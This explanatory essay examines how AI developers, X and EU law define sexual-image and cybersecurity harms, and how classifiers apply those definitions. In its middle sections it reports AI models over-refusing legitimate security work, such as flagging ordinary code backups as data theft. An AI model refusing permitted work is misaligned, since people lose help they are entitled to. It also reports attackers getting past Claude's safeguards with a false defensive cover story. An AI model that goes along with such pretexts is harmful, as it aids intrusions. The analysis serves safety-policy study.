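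For a random sample of 20,000, the margin of error on the 65 percent is less than one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap with the Times's 41 percent. The Center included men and children, and its definition of sexual images covered swimwear. Researchers measuring this harm and developers building the filter both have to decide whether a bikini counts.

The percentages measure what the images looked like, and none of the three figures shows how many images altered a real person's photograph against their wishes. Musk's picture of himself would count as sexualised under the Center's definition, and so would a picture of an invented woman on a beach. Still, complaints from women who found altered pictures of themselves show that the abuse was real and widespread.

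### Whether the wording was to blame

The best evidence for a definitional gap is that some limit on nudity seems to have applied on X, and users asked in huge numbers for images just within it. AI Forensics, reporting alongside the magazine Wired, found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than its account on X, including full nudity. In its remedy, X also named the missing class of images, "revealing clothing such as bikinis". If a filter that already covered such images had merely malfunctioned, X would have had less reason to announce a new rule about clothing.

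This explanation fits the images of children less well. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of its own policy. The images later came down. The policy's wording was already broad enough to cover them. The filter may have used a narrower definition than the policy, for example if its developers had trained it to detect only nudity. It may also have misjudged the children's ages, or xAI may not have screened these images at all.

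Permissive design is another part of the explanation. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting and a chatbot with a "sexy" mode. In a January risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that Grok gave users access to "all manner of adult content with few restrictions" unless they turned on its children's mode. Most developers can filter out anything sexual and accept some false positives. A developer that sells sexual content has to separate the permitted kind from the forbidden kind, and the two may differ only in who the picture shows. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line has "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

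It is also unclear whether xAI had meant to forbid bikini edits. Musk treated them as a joke on 31 December, anyone on X could request them for another week, and paying users could even after that. Perhaps nobody at the company objected to them until the public did, in which case the January rule changed the policy rather than repairing a gap. However, X said it would "continue" to have zero tolerance for "unwanted sexual content", which suggests that it had always meant to forbid more than nudity, although it wrote this in the middle of a scandal.

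For adults in swimwear, the public evidence fits an overly narrow definition and a decision to allow the images about equally well. For children, it rules out the policy's wording as the cause, but the cause could still be the filter's definition, its accuracy or the lack of a filter. xAI could settle much of this by publishing the filter's categories and its scores for the images. An auditor could then separate images that scored just under a threshold from images that no rule covered, as Singh and colleagues did for Bluesky. Refusal rates on X would also help. If Grok refused nearly all requests for nudity while granting nearly all requests for bikinis in the same week, the problem was where the line was drawn. The problem was enforcement if Grok granted many requests of both kinds.

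### What the new rule caught

Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes X's announcement of 14 January that it had put technical measures in place against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" by its chatbot's account. The phrase could mean editing photographs of people who are already wearing bikinis, or editing photographs to put people in bikinis. X evidently meant at least the second, because that was the abuse it was responding to, but an annotator working only from this sentence could mislabel many images.

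"Revealing" is also vague, and the example of bikinis seems to have had more effect than the general term. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. If X added those to the list, it would also block edits to ordinary pictures of gymnasts and swimmers, and users who wanted sexualised images could switch to another garment.

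AI Forensics put the share of images showing minimal attire at under 10 percent on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. But X announced the rule on the 14th, so the measurement comes too early to show its full effect. X may have switched on the new filter before announcing it. The paywall of 8 January could also have contributed, but limiting a feature to subscribers mainly reduces the number of images. It would change the percentage only if subscribers ask for different things.

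The rule also applied only to the Grok account on X. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's website and app still let people generate sexual content in private. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images and videos made with Grok's image generator that showed people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to French regulators. xAI's acceptable use policy applied wherever people used its service, so the difference between X and the app came from enforcement.

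xAI, now called SpaceXSI, later changed its written policy. The current version (SpaceXSI, 2026) took effect on 14 August and forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a person's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) first recorded this clause on 12 July, and another ConductAtlas record dates the policy's previous update to 11 May, so the clause probably appeared about four months after the incident, if not earlier. The clause depends on context and sets no threshold for clothing or exposure, so a sexual picture of someone in a leotard can break the rule, while a bikini picture that isn't sexual need not. This is closer to what people objected to in January, but it leaves annotators with more to decide.

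### The EU ban

The European Union responded to the spread of such tools with a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. People call it a ban on "nudification" apps, but Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that it also covers general-purpose image generators and chatbots that lack adequate safeguards.

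For adults, the ban covers any realistic image, video or recording, made without consent, that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. The regulation's preamble lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". An ordinary bikini edit therefore falls outside the ban, even if the woman objects, unless the pose amounts to sexually explicit activity. Much of what Grok produced in January would probably have been lawful under this provision, although other laws might forbid it. The legislators drew the line there so that the ban would leave alone uses such as virtual try-on applications for clothes, which the preamble mentions.

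Whether an edit counts as manipulation also depends on the original picture. Someone who brightens a nude photograph or changes its background has not "manipulated" it in the regulation's sense, because the edit reveals nothing more. A classifier needs to compare the original and edited pictures to apply this test.

If an image is revealing enough to fall under the law, whether it is lawful depends on consent. That consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or alteration, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough.

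Purpose affects who is liable. A deployer, the AI Act's term for a person or organisation that uses a system other than privately, breaks the ban only by using the system in order to make such material, so accidental output doesn't count. A provider, who puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended for this use, or if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Grok's developer would fall under the second test, since Grok isn't marketed as a nudification app.

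A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive, regardless of consent. The preamble allows developers and auditors to test whether a system can be made to produce such material, where national law gives them a defence.

The ban gives safety classifiers a legal role. The preamble lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards and says that providers should take into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report, so if users find requests that a filter's definition doesn't cover, the provider can't simply reply that the filter is working as designed. This matters beyond Grok, since OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude images of real people and, as Köver notes, users can get round those blocks too. The maximum fine is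 €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Parts of the ban's scope are still unsettled, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

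The four written rules give different answers to the same requests. The verdicts below follow the wording, and all the examples concern adults.

| Request | xAI policy, January 2025 | X's rule, January 2026 | SpaceXSI policy, August 2026 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a stranger in a bikini | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden if the context is sexual | Not covered |
| Put a stranger in a leotard | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden if the context is sexual | Not covered |
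| Put oneself in a bikini | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Not covered |
| Realistic nude of a real person, no consent | Forbidden if pornographic | Forbidden | Forbidden | Covered |
| Realistic nude of a real person, explicit consent | Forbidden if pornographic | Forbidden | Unclear | Not covered |
| Realistic nude of an invented person | Probably allowed | Not covered | Probably allowed | Not covered |

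The SpaceXSI verdicts on consenting people are uncertain because the clause appears in a list of ways to violate somebody's privacy or right to publicity. A person who edits their own photograph violates neither, but the clause has no exception for consent.

### Consent is not in the picture

X's rule and the EU ban differ most in how they treat images of people who consented to them. X's rule forbids even the bikini picture that Musk made of himself. It uses clothing as a proxy for consent, presumably because software can detect a bikini in an image but not whether the person consented.

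Two images can be identical even though one woman asked for hers and the other knew nothing about it. A classifier that receives only the image has to give both the same verdict, so it either blocks the consenting woman's image or allows the abusive one. Moving the classifier's threshold, which normally lets developers trade recall against false positives, doesn't help here. As long as consensual and non-consensual images look alike, a stricter threshold blocks both in the same proportion, and the share of blocked images that are abusive stays the same. Researchers have tested image classifiers under several policies, but even a classifier that followed every policy perfectly would lack information about consent.

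Some evidence about consent is available outside the image. When one account asks Grok to undress the person in another account's photograph, X has data showing that the accounts differ. The mismatch is a warning sign but not proof, because people also post pictures of their friends, and a couple may share a joke. The text of a request can contain direct evidence, for example if the user mentions that the person has not agreed. Often the evidence arrives only after publication. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself that Grok had published. A reporting system can act on a complaint like hers, but it can't prevent the first publication, and it depends on the victim finding the image.

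The EU regulation deals with the problem by having providers establish consent outside the classifier. Under its preamble, providers of systems intended to make intimate images should distribute them in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person shown. A provider might compare the face in the photograph with a live picture of the user, which would stop most strangers from using someone else's photograph. The check would not show that the user acted freely, since an abusive partner could be standing next to them.

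## Cybersecurity requests and the problem of authorisation

In most countries, the owner's consent also decides whether breaking into a computer system is a crime. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what worked. The testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. They often write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. A thief does much the same work without permission. The tester's permission is usually in a contract that the AI system never receives.

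OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the code or attack it. The word "my" may be untrue, and even if it is true, it does little to rule out an attack. Much software contains open-source code that anyone may download and study, so a flaw the user finds in their own copy also exists in other people's copies.

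Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that depend on permission. OpenAI forbids breaching "another's system or property" in its usage policies. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, which OpenAI quotes on a help page, also covers dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Anthropic's 2025 policy update supports looking for vulnerabilities with proper consent, according to the technology site Neowin. A judge with the contract could apply these definitions fairly easily, but a classifier has only the conversation. The phrase "in excess" makes the task harder. A tester whose contract covers a company's website has no permission to move on to its payroll system, so the classifier would need information about the terms of the permission as well as whether it exists.

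In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the company's report, a Chinese state-sponsored group had presented itself to Claude as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. Some attackers don't need a cover story. When OpenAI reviewed the accounts of a Korean-language malware operation, it found many ordinary requests about debugging, cryptography and browser development, which looked suspicious only once OpenAI knew who had sent them.

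### What Anthropic and OpenAI block

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories that it trains Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish, based on whether the help benefits attackers or defenders more. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, benefit attackers far more. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a penetration tester's daily work. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones only in context, such as who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It therefore expects to block this whole category until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to favour defence. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin. The classifiers are supposed to allow benign uses.

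OpenAI draws similar lines for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review code and write patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds two examples of restricted dual-use work: searching for vulnerabilities at scale with AI agents, and developing exploit chains.

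| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, ransomware, denial of service, sabotage of physical equipment | Malware, data theft, destructive or unauthorised testing |
| Restricted as dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Proof-of-concept exploits, exploit chains, large-scale vulnerability research |
| Open | Secure coding, patching, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Code review, patching, threat modelling |

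Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list. For example, a tester may need to get past a client's antivirus software to find out whether anyone would notice an intruder. It forbids these techniques anyway because attackers use them so often and can do so much harm with them.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities is unusual because it depends on what other AI models can do. Fable 5 may find flaws that other widely available models would also find, but Anthropic wants to block it from finding flaws those models would miss. A request to check some code reads the same in both cases, and nobody knows how subtle a flaw is until it has been found. A classifier given only the request therefore can't apply the rule. A classifier given the answer would still need information about what rival models can do, and the right verdict changes whenever a competitor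 releases a better model. Anthropic gives an example in its proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic also has to define which activities its cyber classifiers cover. Phishing that delivers malware is a prohibited use, but fraud that relies on persuasion alone, cheating in computer games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets all fall outside the classifiers. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful. It doesn't say which are which, so an outsider can't tell from the list whether another classifier covers a persuasive scam.

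### Handing requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities among the affected subjects, and reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly sent suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, as its *Cyber Safety* explains.

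Having a weaker model answer flagged requests makes false positives less serious, since a harmless user still gets an answer. It also fits Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities fairly well, because attackers can already use the weaker model and its answers give them little they didn't have. The approach disadvantages defenders with hard problems, who wanted the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't solve them.

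Users could see when Fable 5 handed off a cyber request. Anthropic at first kept some of the model's other safeguards invisible, then apologised and made them visible too. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they have to be more robust. Honest users can learn from a notice why the answer got worse, but attackers can also use it to work out whether a request triggered the safeguard.

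### False positives and complaints

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure includes correct catches, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If security work made up one session in a hundred, the safeguards could interrupt all of those sessions and add only one percentage point to the average.

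Clearer figures are available for biology, where the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. According to the Astra system card, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7 percent of benign requests, up from 1 percent. The equivalent figures for cybersecurity could be better or worse, particularly as so much of the legitimate work looks like an attack.

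Security researchers have complained about rejected requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rejected a request as an apparent violation of the usage policy. The error message linked to an application form, and a few days later Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities".

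Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, cites dozens of false-positive reports that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, posted on its public issue tracker. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) adds that the complaints between May and July came from game designers and system administrators as well as security professionals. After an update on 9 July, Codex flagged ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to smuggle data out. A programmer backing up a project and a thief copying an employer's code may type the same command, with only the ownership of the code and the destination differing, which helps explain the mistake. Because these reports come from people with a grievance, they can't show how common the problem is.

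Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In its guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", counting correct decisions as well as mistakes. It asked users to report wrong decisions and planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests. But under its guidance for GPT-5.6, a large number of risky-looking requests can still lead to additional checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to security or biology. If a business that builds on OpenAI's models does not label its traffic by user, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the affected models because of suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity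 checks*. The suspension lasts seven days, and customers can appeal if they need access back sooner.

Anthropic replied more bluntly that it had understood the false positives "would be frustrating for users" and had accepted them. At both companies, the main remedy for people whose work depends on these models is to prove who they are.

### Wider access for verified defenders

OpenAI began piloting identity-based access in February 2026 and divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. It covers recent models in the Opus, Sonnet and Mythos families, but not Fable. Mythos 5, which Anthropic first released only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

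| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
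| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |

Even with verification, Anthropic prohibits some uses in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world. Other restrictions seem to have loosened. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme page described prohibited uses as a fixed category that applicants could not unlock. Red Team Access now includes developing offensive tools and imitating real attackers, which presumably involves some of the techniques that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block for everyone. Relaxing those rules would make sense, since Anthropic forbade the techniques because of who usually uses them.

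OpenAI has measured how much difference an approved account makes. Astra completed 2.4 percent of a set of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, which means simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The requests were the same in both conditions, so their wording can't explain the difference.

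Blue made little difference in a separate test of more aggressive work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of these requests, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI presented the increase as a response to security researchers who had met persistent refusals.

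Many approved users won't see the gains that OpenAI measured for Astra under Blue. OpenAI now applies standard safeguards to Astra for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval, and it requires Red for reduced safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't currently apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets fewer refusals on some older or smaller models, but still has standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

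The programmes also favour applicants who can document their credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with offensive security certificates, and can supply a recent report, statement of work or client reference. This approval covers only the firm's own systems. The firm needs a further approval to use Claude on client work, which is presumably most of its business. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

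### Judging the answer

Most people who ask about security have no verified status. For them, OpenAI relies partly on a training method called safe completion, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned mainly to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. That works poorly when the request could come from either a defender or an attacker, because a wrong guess means the model either fully helps an attacker or refuses a defender.

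Safe-completion training judges the model's answer. It rewards the model for being useful and penalises it for giving help that the safety policy disallows, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can. Suppose someone asks whether a flaw in their web server is serious. The model can explain the flaw, the damage it could do and how to fix it, without providing a working exploit. It doesn't have to decide whether the user owns the server, because the answer should be acceptable even if the user is lying.

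By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's primary measure in its tests of challenging prompts was the safe completion rate, the proportion of responses and actions that its policies allow. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures how often models refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on both measures. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, however, OpenAI suspects that some of the high scores for resisting jailbreaks reflect a general tendency to refuse.

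OpenAI has also extended the method to agents, which can do harm through their actions even if their final message is harmless. For cybersecurity, it used traces of real use to build training environments in which a model learns to act safely as well as answer safely.

Whether an answer counts as safe still depends partly on the user, however. OpenAI tests whether Astra can recognise harmful intent that emerges only over the course of a conversation about violence or self-harm. It has also trained the model to apply a stricter standard to accounts that it considers high-risk, refusing most dual-use cyber requests that Astra would normally allow.

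Safe completion works best when the model can separate the useful part of an answer from the dangerous part, which it often can't do with a proof-of-concept exploit. A defender needs working code to find out whether a flaw is real and how urgently to fix it, but an attacker can run the same code. Even a purely defensive answer may help attackers. Anthropic notes that they can sometimes build an exploit by studying the patch.

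### Topic, purpose, detail or identity

A conversation's topic is less informative about authorisation than anything else a developer could judge. Checking the topic still takes little compute, and the first stage of OpenAI's screening uses it to decide which conversations deserve a closer look.

A stated purpose is informative mainly when it is malicious. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign made much the same claim. OpenAI advises people whose permitted requests were blocked to focus on the defensive outcome they want, which is reasonable advice for honest users, but attackers can follow it too. People rarely claim malicious intent falsely, so Anthropic can sensibly refuse any request that states it, whatever the user's tier. Scoring intent separately from content would let a developer use statements of malicious intent while giving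 little weight to claims of an innocent purpose.

When the developer knows nothing about a user, it seems best to judge the answer by its level of detail. This limits what someone can gain by lying, and still allows answers that teach security or help fix vulnerabilities. The drawback is that genuine testers don't get the exploits they need.

Verified identity is the only one of these options that adds evidence from outside the conversation, so it is the best reason to relax the limit on detail. But it is only indirect evidence of authorisation. A passport shows who somebody is and a certificate shows that they know the trade, but neither shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This addresses authorisation directly, though it relies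 on the applicant's word about tests that haven't happened yet. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted account and trusted users who exceed their approved scope.

Developers can make permission more visible when an AI agent does the testing. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised, compare each sensitive action with that scope before the agent carries it out, and block anything outside it. A program can check whether an address is on a list much more reliably than a classifier can infer permission from a conversation. Because the customer writes the list, the check mainly stops stray agents and careless employees. A customer who lies about owning a server can add it to the list. Developers could guard against that by asking for proof of control, such as placing a specified file on the server, as website owners already do to prove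 that a domain is theirs. Such proof wouldn't help with requests to study source code, where there may be no server to check.

A user can also split a harmful task into parts that each look permitted, so a method that judges one request at a time can miss it. OpenAI therefore assesses risk across whole operations, and it may review or restrict accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. An account's history reveals more than a single message, but it is incomplete if the user has several accounts or uses several companies' models. A professional who looks for vulnerabilities all day also produces a much more alarming record than an attacker who asks a few careful questions. The more weight a developer gives to account history, the more its legitimate security users will need to verify who they are.

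## What a longer definition changes

A definition of one or two sentences leaves annotators and classifiers to judge many cases for themselves. A longer definition can settle more of those cases in advance. In May 2026, Berlin and Swanda published a test of how much this helps with three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They compared short definitions with a constitution for each category. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines.

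Cisco, which employs Berlin and Swanda, has a commercial interest in the result. It sells guardrails against toxicity and hate speech, among other risks, and a tool called Policy Studio that helps customers write policies modelled on these constitutions. Berlin and Swanda have not released the constitutions because the documents contain detailed examples of harmful behaviour. Outsiders can copy the method but can't repeat the test with the same documents.

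### Inside the harassment constitution

The constitution has a short definition much like the published ones, followed by three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. It specifies what each element includes and excludes. For example, an AI system or a hypothetical person is not a real target, and criticism or debate is not hostile personal intent. Readers use a flowchart to check the elements in order, and a conversation that lacks even one of them is not harassment. One test request was for a convincing bomb threat. Two of the four annotators called it harassment, but it has no identifiable victim, so it does not meet the first requirement.

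Other parts of the definition cover borderline cases. Boundary rulings separate harassment from neighbouring categories, for instance by whether the abuse targets an individual or a group. Each worked example gives a conversation, its labels and the reasoning behind them. A list of edge cases records how the team ruled on each dispute it investigated, and these rulings serve as precedents.

The constitution also sets a level of caution for doubtful cases. For harassment the level is "HIGH", which means the reader should flag a conversation only if every required element is unambiguously present. High caution therefore narrows the category, because doubtful conversations go unflagged.

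Berlin and Swanda did not test these parts separately, so the experiment can't show whether the rulings, the examples or something else made the difference.

### Six definitions of each category

The first comparison used 392 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled every item under six definitions of each category. Four of the definitions came from OpenAI's moderation models, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and Aegis, one was a paragraph by Cisco, and one was the constitution. Four human annotators labelled the same items using the constitution. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often each pair of the seven sets of labels differed.

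They also compared three of the annotators with three AI models from different companies, all working from the constitution, and counted how often each trio was not unanimous about the user's intent. All figures below are per 1,000 items.

| Category | Two sets of labels differ | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | Between the other two | 43.4 | 37.9 |
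| Non-violent crime | 209 to 587 | 301.0 | 84.2 |

Most definitions of hate speech centre on attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, which one sentence can express fairly well. Non-violent crime includes piracy, drug manufacture and hacking, and a short definition doesn't settle which offences belong. In the case of greatest disagreement, two sets of labels differed on more than half of the items. The labels from the constitution and the human annotators agreed most, as expected, since the annotators were using the constitution.

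The low figures for hate speech may also reflect the test set. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most of its items were presumably easy to rule out as hate speech under any definition. Llama Guard 3 has no harassment category, so Berlin and Swanda assembled one from three others, which may have added to the disagreement on harassment.

HarmBench sorts its requests into seven categories but doesn't define the boundaries between them. Testing tools such as Promptfoo and Garak include HarmBench's requests, so developers who use those tools adopt the same undefined boundaries.

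### People and models with the same document

The gap between people and models is large only for non-violent crime, where the people disagreed among themselves on about 118 of the 392 items and the models on about 33. For harassment, the difference is about two items.

Much of the human disagreement about crime may come from whether to flag requests for copyrighted material. HarmBench contains many such requests, and Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 similar cases that only one of the four annotators flagged, although the constitution lists piracy as a crime. If that annotator was one of the three in the comparison, piracy accounts for most of the 118. A short training session on that rule might then have closed much of the gap.

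Berlin and Swanda also examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. Annotators often assigned only one category when several applied, for example marking an item as financial harm but not as crime. They also reacted to alarming words without checking the required elements. The models judge each category separately, with the whole constitution supplied each time. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models did better because they apply rules more consistently or because they don't have to remember them.

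### Up to 57 times less disagreement

The second comparison used conversations from WildChat, where harmful content is rare. For each category, Berlin and Swanda took 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. They weighted the results to match real traffic, in which about 0.88 percent of conversations involve harassment. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once using Cisco's paragraph and once using the constitution. The models were three sizes of GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small classifier that takes a written policy as input.

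Using the paragraph as the definition, the other models disagreed with Opus on 1.5 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. Using the constitution, Gemini and the two larger versions of GPT-5.4 disagreed with Opus on fewer than 3 per 1,000.

The figure of 57 comes from the largest improvement, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus on harassing intent fell from 22.9 per 1,000 to 0.4. Across all 30 comparisons with Opus, the median reduction was a little over fivefold. Some of the improvements for hate speech, such as Gemini's fall from 2.5 to 1.7 on hateful content, were small enough that they could be due to chance.

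Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to the constitution's exclusions. With only the paragraph, models flagged fiction with no real victim, insults aimed at the AI, and dual-use questions about security. The constitution excludes these, which settles many disputes but also shrinks the categories, leaving less room for disagreement. If two models each flag at most 2 conversations in 1,000, they can't disagree on more than 4, even if they never flag the same one. In some categories the constitution left few positive examples, as few as 16 for harassment. Comparing the models only on conversations that at least one of them flagged would help show whether they now agree on what harassment is.

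### Disagreement as a sign of a gap

Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find faults in a definition. They have models from several companies apply the constitution to real conversations. Where the verdicts differ, an AI agent traces the difference to a section of the text and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They reason that competent readers of a complete definition should reach the same verdict, so if the readers disagree, the definition has probably left something to their own judgment.

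*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) independently supports this. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, agreement between 13 models and a human annotator averaged about 0.89 on texts that two other people had labelled the same way, but 0.66 on texts they had labelled differently. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that those two people had labelled differently. However, some of those texts may have been unclear in themselves, and a better definition would not help with that.

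Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined OpenAI's Model Spec, which details how the company's models should behave. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two values and collected answers from five OpenAI models. All five models failed a check against the spec in 9.7 percent of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they differed least.

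Three AI judges did these checks, and any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of verdicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disputes to different readings of the spec. In one scenario, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge objected that omitting well-established theories sacrifices accuracy, while another accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so ordinary requests should cause fewer disputes, but a long spec still doesn't guarantee agreement.

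Sometimes the reader, rather than the definition, is at fault. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes annotators who misunderstood what they were supposed to judge from those who found a real ambiguity, such as whether a model responds adequately if it merely deflects a harmful remark. Misunderstandings call for clearer instructions, while ambiguities call for a better policy. Berlin and Swanda also accept that some disagreements don't reveal a gap, and that the AI agent's suggested corrections sometimes mislead reviewers. Cisco was less careful when it announced the study, claiming that each remaining case "points to a specific sentence that is ambiguous or incomplete".

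### A precise definition that was too narrow

The first harassment constitution, from February 2025, already had the three required elements and explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65 percent of the items that annotators considered harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians, and six had generic targets, such as an unspecified child. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 misses as harassment.

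A later version, 1.5, missed 48 percent. Its false positive rate also fell, from 1.7 to 1.2 percent, so the revision did not simply flag more of everything. But the sample was small. If 26 misses were 65 percent, there were about 40 harassing items, so the revision caught about seven more and still missed about 19.

Berlin and Swanda describe four of the changes, which cover what counts as a real target, threats quoted in reports, threats a user asks the model to polish, and threats made as part of a fraud. None specifically addresses defamation of politicians, so many of the 17 requests may still be missed.

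The team's method could explain this, because it finds faults by looking for disagreements between models. A clear exclusion produces few disagreements, since every model that follows it lets the request pass. Human annotators exposed the gap here. Cisco makes a related point about Policy Studio, which tests a draft policy on conversations and also checks its text for omissions, because some gaps never appear in the data.

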